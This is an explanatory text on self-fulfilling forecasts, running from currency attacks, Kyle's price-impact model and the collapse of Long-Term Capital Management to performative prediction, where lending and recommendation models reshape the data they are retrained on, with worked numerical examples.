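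Like the bank in Merton's story, the pound may have had two fixed points, and could have held, at least for some time, if traders had expected it to. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) studies how one large trader affects which outcome occurs. In its model, a currency has strength θ, and its fixed rate fails if traders sell at least a share θ of the most they could sell. Selling costs t, mostly in interest, and pays 1 if the rate fails. Everyone has slightly imprecise information about θ.

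If all traders are small, the rate fails whenever θ is below 1 − t. A trader who is undecided about selling doesn't know whether her information is more or less pessimistic than other traders'. To her, the share of others who will sell is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so an attack succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and she sells if that probability is more than t.

Now suppose that t is 0.4 and that a single trader controls a quarter of the potential selling.

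| Who is in the market | The rate fails if its strength is below |
|---|---|
| Small traders only | 0.60 |
| A large trader who sells secretly and knows much less than the others | 0.60 |
| A large trader who sells secretly and knows much more than the others | 0.70 |
| A large trader who sells first, openly, and knows much more than the others | 1.00 |

In the last case, the small traders ignore their own information and copy the large one, so they don't sell unless he does. His size then matters only because it draws attention to what he does. These results assume that he profits from a devaluation, unlike a pension fund that holds a lot of British shares.

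Schlesinger may have done for sellers in 1992 what the open trader does in the model. He had no bet against the pound, but after his remarks, each trader knew that the others had probably read them too. Soros probably hastened a devaluation that was already likely, and his influence made his own forecast more accurate, much as the expert's announcement did in the weighted-average model of forecasting. It made the Bank of England's dealers less accurate. Less than two weeks earlier, they had described the mood as "a good deal more positive".

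### Kyle's rule for price impact

Soros could sell billions of pounds at nearly the same price because the Bank of England had promised to buy them. Most large traders have no such buyer, so their orders move the price against them. In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle showed why, in a model with one trader who knows what a share is really worth, other traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and competing dealers who set the price. The dealers see only the total order flow. A large order to buy might come from the informed trader, so they raise the price:

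p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, x is the informed trader's order, u is everyone else's, and λ is the price impact of one share. Kyle found that λ = σ_v / (2σ_u), where σ_v is the dealers' uncertainty about the share's value and σ_u is the typical size of the uninformed orders. Each share traded therefore moves the price more when uninformed orders are smaller, because they do less to conceal the informed trader's order.

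Suppose that a share costs $100, σ_v is $10 and σ_u is 500,000 shares. Then λ is $1 per 100,000 shares. The informed trader knows that the share is worth $110. If the other orders happen to cancel out, she makes the following profits:

| Shares bought | Price paid | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $101 | $9 | $0.9 million |
| 500,000 | $105 | $5 | $2.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | $110 | $0 | $0 |
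| 1,500,000 | $115 | −$5 | −$7.5 million |

Her best order is 500,000 shares, which moves the price halfway to its true value. If she thinks λ is half its actual size, she will buy a million shares and make nothing, even though she is right about the value. A small investor with the same information could buy a hundred shares without knowing λ.

A large trader's holdings are also worth less than their market price suggests. After she buys 500,000 shares at $105, they are worth $52.5 million on paper. If she has to sell them all before anyone else learns the true value, her selling pushes the price back to $100 by the same rule, and she gets only $50 million.

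### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, began trading in 1994. Its partners included two leading finance theorists, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". The fund looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one, and bet against the more expensive one. For example, Royal Dutch and Shell split the income of one oil group in a fixed ratio, but their shares traded at a different ratio.

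The gaps were tiny, so LTCM needed borrowed money to make worthwhile profits. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* describes a $5 billion position that required only $100 million to $125 million of the fund's own capital. After fees, investors earned 43 percent in 1995 and 41 percent in 1996.

Some of the bets made their own success more likely. LTCM and others bought Italian government bonds because they expected Italy to join Europe's monetary union. Their purchases lowered Italy's borrowing costs, which reduced its budget deficit and may have helped it qualify.

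LTCM relied on holding many unrelated positions, so that they would rarely all lose money at once. If n positions each have a typical annual swing of σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the typical swing of the whole portfolio is

σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With twenty positions and a σ of $100 million, the total is about $760 million if ρ is 0.1, $1.2 billion if it is 0.3, and $2 billion if it is 1. LTCM had measured correlations of 0.1 or less in five years of data but assumed about 0.3 to be safe. Its model implied that the fund's value would vary by 14.5 percent a year, but before the crisis it varied by only 11 percent.

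The correlations were low because oil shares, Italian bonds and American mortgages have little to do with one another, but they can have the same owners. Other banks and funds had seen LTCM's profits and started looking for similar trades. Some had already copied LTCM's partners in the 1980s, when the partners worked at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. If a rival's model showed hardly any profit in a bond that Salomon was buying, the rival adjusted the model until it showed one. MacKenzie argues that by 1998 this imitation had created a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions across many firms. If one firm had to sell, its sales would lower the value of the others' holdings, and the low correlations of earlier years would no longer apply.

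On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, which were often the ones LTCM had bet against. The fund had already lost about 15 percent of its capital by the end of July, and it lost another $1.8 billion in August. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), it then held over $125 billion in assets on $2.3 billion of capital, a ratio of about 54 to 1. The ratio had been about 27 to 1 at the start of the year, which was normal for a large investment bank. In September, lenders demanded more collateral, and LTCM struggled to sell because its positions were so large. Fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion and took it over. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) says that the fund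 lost more than 90 percent of its capital that year.

Forced selling can ruin several funds at once, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a fund has $4 billion of its own capital and holds $100 billion in bonds, and its lenders allow it at most $25 of bonds for each dollar of capital. Bond prices then fall by 1 percent. The fund now has $3 billion of capital and $99 billion in bonds, so it must sell $24 billion to get down to its new limit of $75 billion. Assume that every $10 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.1 percent after the sale.

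- **If no other fund holds these bonds,** the sale lowers their price by 0.24 percent. That forces a much smaller second sale, then a smaller third one, and the fund survives with about $2.8 billion.
- **If ten such funds hold the same bonds,** they sell $240 billion between them, and the price falls by 2.4 percent. Each has $1.2 billion left and must sell another $43 billion. The price falls by a further 4.3 percent, and all ten are bankrupt.

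Each fund could have calculated its own price impact correctly and still have failed, because it also needed to know how much the others would have to sell.

Nobody knows how much of LTCM's loss came from the general rush to safety and how much from other funds selling the same assets. MacKenzie relies heavily on interviews with LTCM's partners and their competitors, who had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't make them look reckless. Still, overlapping ownership explains why positions with so little else in common lost money together. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets also concluded that LTCM's models had underestimated how much its own positions affected markets.

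LTCM was right about where many prices would end up. A position in two nearly identical bonds, for example, had to make a profit if the fund could hold it until both bonds were repaid. But the fund had borrowed so much that it also needed to predict prices in the meantime, which depended on who else had to sell. It could not have predicted this from five years of data on calm markets with fewer imitators.

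### Prices that nobody can predict

Obvious price gaps become rarer as more traders learn to spot them. The economist Paul Samuelson worked out the limit of this process in 1965, in a proof about futures contracts, which fix a price today for delivery on a later date. Let P be the price of wheat on the delivery date. Samuelson assumed that today's futures price, F_t, is the best possible forecast of P from everything known today:

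F_t = E_t[P]

Tomorrow's futures price will be the best forecast from everything known tomorrow. Today's best guess of that forecast can only be today's forecast, because anyone who expected it to be higher should already have raised today's. So

E_t[F_{t+1}] = E_t[E_{t+1}[P]] = E_t[P] = F_t

and the expected change in the futures price is always zero.

The price of wheat itself can still be predictable. Suppose that wheat normally costs $100, and that half of any deviation disappears each month, apart from new shocks. If wheat costs $108 today, traders expect $104 next month and $102 the month after, so they will pay $102 for wheat delivered in two months. If the price next month is $104 as expected, the futures price stays at $102. If it is $106, the futures price rises to $103. Everyone can see that wheat will probably get cheaper, but nobody can make money from this expected fall by trading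 futures.

The proof assumes many competing traders, none large enough to move the market, who know the probabilities and don't require extra payment for taking risks. It also takes the behaviour of wheat prices as given, so it leaves out the feedback that interested Soros. Samuelson warned that the theorem does not show that real markets work well.

Better forecasting thus removes relative predictability in the futures market, where no forecast can then beat "no change". Successful control also removed the relative predictability of inflation, but it worked differently, because a central bank can stop a foreseeable disturbance from affecting inflation. Traders who foresee a bad harvest can't prevent it, and only raise the futures price as soon as they see it coming.

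In Kyle's model, dealers can't predict the next price change, but the informed trader can, because she knows something they don't. If prices already reflected everything she knew, she would have no reason to pay for research.

### When accurate forecasts cost money

*A Rational Route to Randomness*, by William Brock and Cars Hommes (1997), models a market of many small producers, like the potato growers. Each producer can either assume for free that the price will be the same as last time or pay for a perfect forecast that accounts for what all the others are doing. Producers tend to switch to whichever method has recently been more profitable.

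Suppose that growers respond more strongly than before, so that an average expectation of e dollars leads to a price of 24 − 2e. The fixed point is still $8. But if they all expect last year's price and that was $8.10, the price will be $7.80 this year, then $8.40, $7.20 and $9.60. If a share n of them buys the perfect forecast, each deviation from $8 is

2(1 − n) / (1 + 2n)

times as large as the one before, and in the opposite direction. The swings shrink if more than a quarter of the growers buy it.

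The trouble is that when the price is steady, last year's price is just as accurate as the perfect forecast and costs nothing. Brock and Hommes describe the speed of switching by a number β. If the forecast costs C dollars, the share who buy it when the price is steady is

n = 1 / (1 + e^{βC})

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With C = $1, the results are as follows.

| Speed of switching (β) | Share buying the forecast when the price is steady | Size of the next deviation, if this one is $1 |
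|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.50 |
| 1 | 27% | $0.95 |
| 2 | 12% | $1.42 |
| 5 | 0.7% | $1.96 |

When β is 0, growers ignore profits and choose at random, and the price settles down. When β is 2, any small disturbance grows. Once the swings are large enough to make the forecast worth its cost, many growers buy it and the price calms down. Then they stop buying it, and the swings grow again. Brock and Hommes proved that as β rises, the price first alternates between high and low years, and that fast enough switching can lead to chaos. A chaotic price never settles into a repeating cycle, and a tiny error in measuring today's price eventually ruins any long-range forecast.

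This model produces chaos only if the accurate forecast costs money and the market is unstable when everyone relies on last year's price. If the forecast were free, at least half of the growers would always use it, and the price would settle at $8 however quickly they switched. So cheaper forecasts make the market steadier, while growers who are quicker to abandon an expensive forecast can make it chaotic. No single grower noticeably influences the price here, but a single learner with enough influence can also produce chaos, as in the lending model in the next section.

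## A lending model retrained on people who respond to it

When a bank refits its lending model to the latest repayment records, those records show how customers behaved under the old model, and they may behave differently under the new one. A potato grower who expects last year's price has much the same problem. The bank's usual remedy is to collect new records and refit again. The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* worked out the conditions under which this cycle settles on a stable model, and tested the cycle on simulated loan applicants.

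### Applicants who adjust to the model

The simulation uses a public credit dataset from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The researchers picked 18,357 borrowers so that roughly half (45 percent) had defaulted, and used ten features of each borrower, such as age and monthly income. The simulated bank multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a risk score, and converts the score into a probability of default.

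Applicants can change three of the features: the share of their available credit that they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. They know the bank's weights and want a low score, but changing a feature takes effort. If θ is the weight on a feature, an applicant who moves it from x to x′ gains θ(x − x′) and pays a cost of (x′ − x)²/(2ε). The best compromise is

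x′ = x − εθ

The features are in standard deviations, so if ε is 0.5 and the weight is 0.4, every applicant lowers the feature by 0.2 standard deviations. A larger ε means that features are easier to change. Changing a feature has no effect on repayment, so an applicant who closes a credit line to please the bank is as likely to default as before.

The distribution map, D(θ), is the function from a deployed model to the data that the population then produces. Here it takes the bank's weights and returns the original borrowers with three of their features shifted. The result doesn't depend on earlier models, because applicants in the simulator, part of the software package WhyNot, start from their original features in every round. Real applicants who had closed credit lines would probably not reopen them each time the bank changed its model.

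Sensitivity is a bound on how far the data shift when the deployed model changes by one unit. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. W is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance that the points in one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. In the simulation, changing the weights by some distance moves every applicant by at most ε times that distance, so the ε in the applicants' costs is also the sensitivity. It corresponds to what earlier sections called influence, for models with many weights instead of a single published number.

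### Stable models and optimal models

A performatively stable model is optimal for the data its own deployment produces, so a bank that retrains it gets the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible error once its effect on the data is counted. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, then

- θ is **stable** if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)), where the data stay the same.
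- θ is **optimal** if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)), where the data change with the model.

The two can differ even in a simple case, adapted here from *Performative Prediction* with invented numbers. Half of a bank's borrowers look risky and half look safe. If the bank charged everyone the same interest, 70 percent of the risky group and 30 percent of the safe group would default. But the bank charges more to borrowers it forecasts are more likely to default. Each point a group's forecast is above 50 percent adds 0.2 points to its default rate, and each point below 50 subtracts 0.2.

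| Model | Forecast for the risky group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the bank varied its interest rates | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risky group's chance of default, and the high interest rates that follow push more of the group into default. This makes the group easier to predict, because outcomes vary less when nearly everyone defaults than when half do. For the same reason, the model exaggerates the safety of the safe group. Its low error comes partly from steering, which the next section covers. Retraining would undo the exaggeration, because a bank that forecasts 83 percent default and sees 77 percent will lower its forecast.

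A bank can check whether a model is stable by refitting it on data the bank already has and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check whether the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that its own use would produce. A stable model is thus rather like a self-confirming equilibrium.

### When retraining comes to rest

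Retraining is easiest to follow with a model that consists of a single number. Suppose a bank forecasts an average loss of θ dollars per loan, and the actual loss is

y = 10 + εθ

If ε is positive, a pessimistic forecast leads the bank to raise interest rates, which causes more defaults. If ε is negative, a pessimistic forecast leads it to help struggling borrowers, which prevents defaults. After each round, the bank uses the loss it just saw (a negative loss is a profit) as its next forecast.

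| Response (ε) | Successive forecasts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88 | Swings more and more widely around 4.55 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 | Grows without limit |

The fixed point is 10/(1 − ε). Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by ε, so the forecasts converge if ε is between −1 and 1.

The central theorem of *Performative Prediction* extends this to models with many weights. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

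ε < γ/β

where ε is the sensitivity, and γ and β describe the error measure that the bank minimises. Plotted against the weights, the average error on a given dataset forms a valley with the best model at the bottom. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the valley curves. If γ is small, many models are almost equally good, so a slight change in the data can move the best one a long way. The number β is an upper limit on how much the slope of the valley changes when a data point moves by one unit. In the one-number example, with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the size of ε is below 1.

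Hardt and Mendler-Dünner briefly set out the proof's three steps in their survey. Suppose two banks have models a distance d apart, and each bank retrains its model on the data that model has produced.

1. The two datasets differ by at most εd, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. The slopes of the two error valleys therefore differ by at most βεd at any point.
3. Each valley curves by at least γ, so their bottoms are at most βεd/γ apart.

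Retraining thus multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, any two models get closer with each round, and all models approach the same stable model.

With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds are enough to bring a model a thousand times closer to the stable one. With a ratio of 0.9 it can take 66 rounds, and with 0.99 nearly 690, so a bank whose influence was growing might notice that retraining needed more rounds well before it failed. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same ratio determines whether a forecaster who keeps retraining can give valid margins of error.

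Retraining may never settle if the error measure isn't curved. Suppose a bank chooses θ between −1 and 1 to minimize θy, which is a straight line in θ for any given y, and its choice then sets y to εθ. If y is even slightly positive, the best choice is −1. That makes y negative, so the best choice becomes 1, which makes y positive again. The choice alternates forever, even if ε is 0.001.

When influence is weak, the stable model is also nearly the best one. *Performative Prediction* proves that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the error on one case can change when that case moves by one unit. The bank can then get close to the optimum by retraining, without working out how applicants respond.

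### What the simulated bank did

The researchers penalised large weights, which gave the error function a curvature γ of about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for sensitivities below about 0.027. They tried sensitivities of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, so the theorem covered only the first. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity was small and failed to settle when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, retraining settled near the optimal model at a sensitivity of 25, roughly a thousand times the guaranteed limit, and oscillated at 100.

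The theorem has to allow for the worst response that a given sensitivity permits, and the simulated applicants respond much more mildly. Everyone lowers a feature by the same amount, εθ, so everyone's score falls equally and the ranking of applicants doesn't change. The bank could restore its original decisions just by lowering its cut-off. This may be why its accuracy stayed near 70 percent even at a sensitivity of 80. (Predicting that nobody will default would be right 55 percent of the time.)

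Very high sensitivities are also hard to imagine in real life. At a sensitivity of 100, a weight of only 0.1 would make every applicant change the feature by ten standard deviations. The simulation therefore illustrates the mathematics well but is weak evidence about banks, because it simulates how the real borrowers in its data would respond.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) simulates a more disruptive response, in which applicants replace their changeable features with those of another borrower chosen at random. These features then become less informative about who will default, so the retrained model relies less on them and more on features that applicants can't change. Retraining makes the model harder to game, even though the bank isn't told which features applicants are changing.

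Keeping old data also helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) compared retraining on the latest round alone with retraining on several past rounds, over 500 runs of a credit simulation. Using more rounds made the error oscillate less, though the error was sometimes higher along the way. The paper also proves that using past rounds makes retraining converge in a wider range of problems.

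The simulated bank sees whether every applicant defaults, whereas a real bank learns this only about the people it lends to. If a real bank rejects everyone with more than five credit lines, it gets no evidence about whether they would have repaid, and it retrains on the others. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can distort retraining and undermine the guarantee that it converges. They propose that the bank assume a range of plausible default rates for the people it rejects and prepare for the worst case in that range. Records of similar people the bank accepted in the past can narrow the range over time.

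### A bank that anticipates its own effect

A bank that knew ε in the one-number example would not need to wait for retraining to converge, because it could forecast the fixed point, 10/(1 − ε), immediately. In practice, it has only an estimate, ε̂. It therefore forecasts 10/(1 − ε̂), which exceeds the actual loss by

10(ε̂ − ε)/(1 − ε̂)

The same small mistake about ε then costs much more when the bank's influence is large.

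| True ε | Estimated ε | Forecast loss | Actual loss | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | $10.87 | $11.09 | $0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | $11.36 | $11.14 | $0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | $83.33 | $85.00 | $1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | $125.00 | $122.50 | $2.50 |

To keep its error to about 20 cents when ε is 0.9, the bank would need to know ε to within about 0.002, ten times more precisely than when ε is 0.1. So the bank's error in dollars can grow with its influence even if it estimates ε more precisely. But the error is 2 percent of the forecast in every row. It grows in dollars because the losses grow, as each forecast of higher losses causes higher losses, which raise the next forecast.

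If borrowers' losses move against the forecast, a mistake in estimating ε costs less as the bank's influence grows. An estimate that is off by 0.02 costs about 18 cents when the true ε is −0.1 but about 11 cents when it is −0.9, because the bank's response keeps losses low.

The bank can learn ε from how its forecasts change as it retrains. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that two rounds are enough if the response is linear and there is no noise. If the forecasts run 10, 15, 17.5, the second change is half the first, so ε is 0.5 and the fixed point is 20. The method works even when retraining diverges. If the forecasts run 10, −2, 12.4, the changes are −12 and 14.4, so ε is −1.2.

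However, the evidence disappears as retraining succeeds. With an ε of 0.5, the first change in the forecast is $10, but the ninth is 4 cents, which ordinary variation in loan losses would hide. A bank that has used the same stable model for years has no changes in its forecast to learn from, like the pollster who publishes 57.1 percent at every election. The method can also give the wrong answer if borrowers' responses change between rounds.

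*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) tested methods for finding the optimal model instead of the stable one. The most successful method first estimates how the data change in response to different models, then calculates which model would have the lowest error. On the credit simulator, it did better than repeated retraining and needed far less data than a method that searched for the optimum by trial and error. But it depends on a reasonable description of how people respond, and the bank has to try out models before it knows whether they are good.

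### When correcting mistakes leads to chaos

A bank that doesn't know its influence can still avoid wild swings by correcting its forecast more slowly. Suppose ε is −1.2, but the bank moves only halfway from its old forecast to the latest loss. Its forecasts then run 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55, instead of swinging more and more widely. If it moves a fraction η of the way each time, each round multiplies its distance from the fixed point by

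1 − η(1 − ε)

With η at one half, this is −0.1 when ε is −1.2, but −2 when ε is −5. Reducing η to one quarter brings it back to −0.5, so the forecasts converge again. However slowly the bank corrects itself, enough negative influence will make it overshoot, but for any given negative influence there is a slow enough rate of correction. (Slow correction doesn't help when ε is above 1, because every step then leads away from the fixed point.)

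In the one-number example, the swings grow forever. When a model's weights have to stay within limits, growing swings can turn into chaos. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that this can happen to a single learner. The learner predicts an outcome from two features, giving weight p to the first and 1 − p to the second. The outcome moves in the opposite direction from the prediction, by L times the prediction's size, plus random noise. Ideally, the learner would predict zero, but its weights have to add up to 1, so it does best by putting most of the weight on the feature that varies less. In their simulation, the stable weight is 0.7, which is also optimal.

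The learner updates its weight in each round by the rule

p_next = p / (p + (1 − p)e^{u(p − 0.7)}), where u = 20η(1 + L)

and η is again the learning rate. The rule lowers the weight when it is above 0.7 and raises it when it is below. The strength of the correction, u, grows with L because the error includes both the prediction and the outcome's movement in the opposite direction. A learner with more influence therefore sees larger errors and makes larger corrections, even though its learning rate is the same.

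To see when the corrections become too large, suppose the weight is off by a small amount d. The rule subtracts u(p − 0.7), or ud, from the log-odds of the weight, log(p/(1 − p)). Near 0.7, a deviation of d changes the log-odds by d/(0.7 × 0.3), or d/0.21. The next deviation is therefore

(1 − 0.21u)d

It is smaller than d in magnitude only if u is below 2/0.21, or about 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, u is 1 + L, so the stable point becomes unstable when L reaches about 8.5.

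Piliouras and Yu show chaotic behaviour at an influence of 14, where each small deviation more than doubles and changes sign. The table gives the first weights their rule produces without noise, starting from 0.2.

| Influence (L) | Learning rate (η) | Weights in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34 |
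| 14 | 0.025 | 0.20, 0.91, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 |

Their theorem covers learners with two features and any fixed learning rate, under a mild condition on how the features vary together. Once influence is large enough, the weights can follow cycles of every possible length. Any two runs that start from different points in a certain infinite set also come arbitrarily close together again and again but always separate later. The theorem doesn't guarantee that most starting points behave this way. In the simulation, though, the weights and the error moved erratically, and the weights still did so when the researchers added noise.

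The influence in the theorem can belong to one learner or be spread across many. A thousand lenders, each with an influence of 0.014, have the same total influence as one lender with an influence of 14. If they all start from the same model and learn at the same rate, they overcorrect together. Each could reasonably consider itself too small to matter, as could each of the funds that copied Long-Term Capital Management.

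The chaos comes from the size of the learner's steps. Piliouras and Yu also prove that, under some technical conditions, the weights converge for any given amount of influence if the learning rates are small enough. At an influence of 14, they converge for rates below about 0.032. But a slow learner also takes longer to adjust to changes it did not cause. A learner that accounted for its own influence would not need small steps, because it could calculate the weight of 0.7 and stay there. The rule that links predictions to outcomes is the same throughout, so growing influence makes this world unpredictable only to someone who can't work out how the learner reacts to its own errors.

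### Choosing at random among past models

The original theorem assumes a limit on the bank's influence. If borrowers' outcomes change abruptly at some forecast, there may be no stable model, just as there may be no correct public forecast. Suppose a bank gives a group of borrowers intensive help whenever it forecasts that more than half of them will default. With help nobody defaults, and without it everybody does. If the bank retrains on the latest round each time, its forecast default rate will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A similar jump occurs in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is just below the cut-off for extra help are much more likely to graduate than pupils just above it.

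Once influence exceeds the limit, a stable model can be very hard to find, even if one exists and the response is smooth. In general, finding one is as hard as solving a large family of fixed-point problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both problems by having the bank keep all its past models and pick one at random for each applicant. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that the mixture is approximately stable, however much the bank influences applicants, if the bank trains its models with a "no-regret" algorithm.

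Regret is the learner's total error minus the total error of the single model that would have been best in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero. Like the K29 algorithm for calibrated forecasts, such algorithms work even against an opponent, so borrowers who respond to the model are no obstacle. If the learner's regret over T rounds is Regret(T), the expected error of the mixture is at most

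Regret(T)/T

above that of the best single model on the same data.

For many common error measures, retraining on all past data instead of just the latest round is a no-regret algorithm. In the example with the jump, the bank's forecasts become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, and converge to one half. If the error measure has some minimum curvature, the gap in the theorem shrinks in proportion to (log T)/T, so the gap after a thousand rounds is about a seventh of the gap after a hundred.

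A stable mixture can still forecast badly. In the example with the jump, the bank ends up forecasting about 50 percent for groups where either everybody or nobody defaults. No single forecast would do better in that example, but in other cases one would. Suppose the loss is y = 10 + 1.2θ and the bank may forecast anything from −$100 to $100. If it starts at zero and retrains on all its past data, its forecast eventually reaches $100, when the actual loss is $130. No permitted forecast fits those losses better, so the result is stable. But if the bank had forecast a profit of $50, the forecast would have been exactly right.

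Lenders might also object to the randomness, since two applicants with identical records could get different decisions. In the example with the jump, the choice of model hardly matters, because nearly all the later models forecast about one half. In other cases, the models' forecasts could differ a lot.

### The part of the outcome that the model doesn't cause

Hardt argues that even when a model strongly influences its own data, retraining tends to recover the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, rather than amplify the model's initial errors. In his example, 90 percent of what makes people click on an item on a website is its position in the ranking, and only 10 percent is its quality. Repeated retraining will still eventually rank the items by quality.

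In the basic version of his model, the average outcome for a person with features x is

a·s(x) + b·f(x)

where s is the stable signal, f is the current forecast, and a and b are their strengths. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, as on the website. A careful borrower has a stable signal of 1 and a careless one has a signal of 2, but the bank's first model gives them risk scores of 5 and 0. Each round of retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error. The scores are in the right order after 18 rounds, and they gradually approach 1 and 2. The model's influence slows the correction down but doesn't prevent it, because the stable signal pushes in the same direction every time.

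If b is more than 1, ordinary retraining diverges, but a penalty on large forecasts can stop it. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining gives

f_next = (a·s + b·f)/(1 + δ)

which converges if b is positive and less than 1 + δ. Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and δ is 3. The scores of the two borrowers settle at 0.5 and 1, which is the right order, but the actual outcomes are 2 and 4. The bank can therefore tell who is riskier but not how large its losses will be. If it only needs the order, it can rescale its forecasts to the same overall size after each round, and this works however large b is.

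Accurate forecasts can even rank borrowers in the wrong order. With these numbers, the only forecasts that would come exactly true are −1 and −2, because 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 and 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2. They make the careless borrower look safer than the careful one. A bank that cared only about accuracy would prefer them to forecasts that rank its customers correctly.

The same mathematics applies when developers train a language model partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a tenth of each training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of human text shrinks by a tenth each round. If the developers also keep all the text from earlier rounds, the gap still closes, but more slowly. These results assume unlimited data, so they leave out the rare words and facts that a finite sample can miss.

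However, retraining can rank borrowers in the wrong order if the model influences some more than others. Suppose that a is 1 and that higher interest rates harm poor borrowers much more than rich ones, so that b is 0.8 for a poor borrower and 0.2 for a rich one. The poor borrower is safer, with a stable signal of 1 compared with 2 for the rich borrower. Retraining without a penalty gives the poor borrower a score of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and the rich borrower 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5. Both forecasts come true, so the bank has no reason to suspect from its records that the poor borrower would have been the better risk at the same interest rate.

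## Platforms that can steer the people they predict

A video platform can make its viewers easier to predict and earn more from them at the same time, whereas a bank that makes risky borrowers easier to predict by pushing them into default usually loses money on them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning from steering, using the example of a platform that predicts how long each viewer will watch each channel and recommends the channels with the highest predictions. The platform can lower its prediction error by learning, which means modelling viewers and channels better, or by steering, which means changing what they do, for example by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike or by recommending addictive videos.

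### Learning and steering

Suppose the platform replaces its current model φ with a new model θ. In the notation of the lending model, the new model's error in use is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

This follows from simple algebra, but it separates two causes of error. Learning lowers the first term, which is the new model's error on people as they behave now. Steering lowers the term in brackets, which is the change in error caused by people responding to the new model.

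In this example with invented numbers, the errors are average squared errors in predicted watch time.

| Model | Error on existing data | Change when viewers respond | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| A: identifies viewers' tastes better | 300 | −20 | 280 |
| B: favours serials with cliffhangers | 380 | −200 | 180 |

A firm will choose A if it compares the models on its existing records, but B if it tries each model on some of its viewers and keeps whichever predicts best. The live trial can lead the firm to steer viewers without anyone intending to, because it measures both effects together.

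### Performative power

The most a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Performative power is the largest average change a firm can cause in its participants by changing its algorithm:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of algorithms the firm could adopt, and N is the number of participants. z(u) is what participant u does now, z_f(u) is what u would do under algorithm f, and dist is the difference between the two. E is the average over chance, and "sup" is the largest effect across the algorithms in F. Sensitivity, by contrast, is a limit on the effect per unit of change in the model.

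Whoever applies the definition has to choose the participants and the behaviour. For power over viewers, z might be the minutes of radical content that each person watches in a week, and for power over creators, the length and style of their videos. Increases and decreases don't cancel out. If an update makes half the viewers watch ten minutes more radical content and the other half ten minutes less, the firm's power is at least ten minutes, even though the total is unchanged. Any single measured effect gives only a lower bound, because some other algorithm might have a larger effect.

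A regulator can use this measure without deciding which companies compete in the same market, a decision that is hard to make when services are free and serve several groups at once. But a platform can have a lot of this power without causing harm, for example if it could easily get people to watch more science lectures.

A firm with little power can't gain much from steering. By definition, no algorithm moves people by more than P on average from what they do now, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart. Let L be the most that the error on one person can change when that person's data move by one unit. Evaluating a model on one of these datasets instead of another then changes its average error by at most 2LP. The proof uses this bound twice, once for the model that the firm learned from past records and once for the optimal model, so the learned model's error in use is at most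 4LP above the optimum.

### Monopolists and competitors

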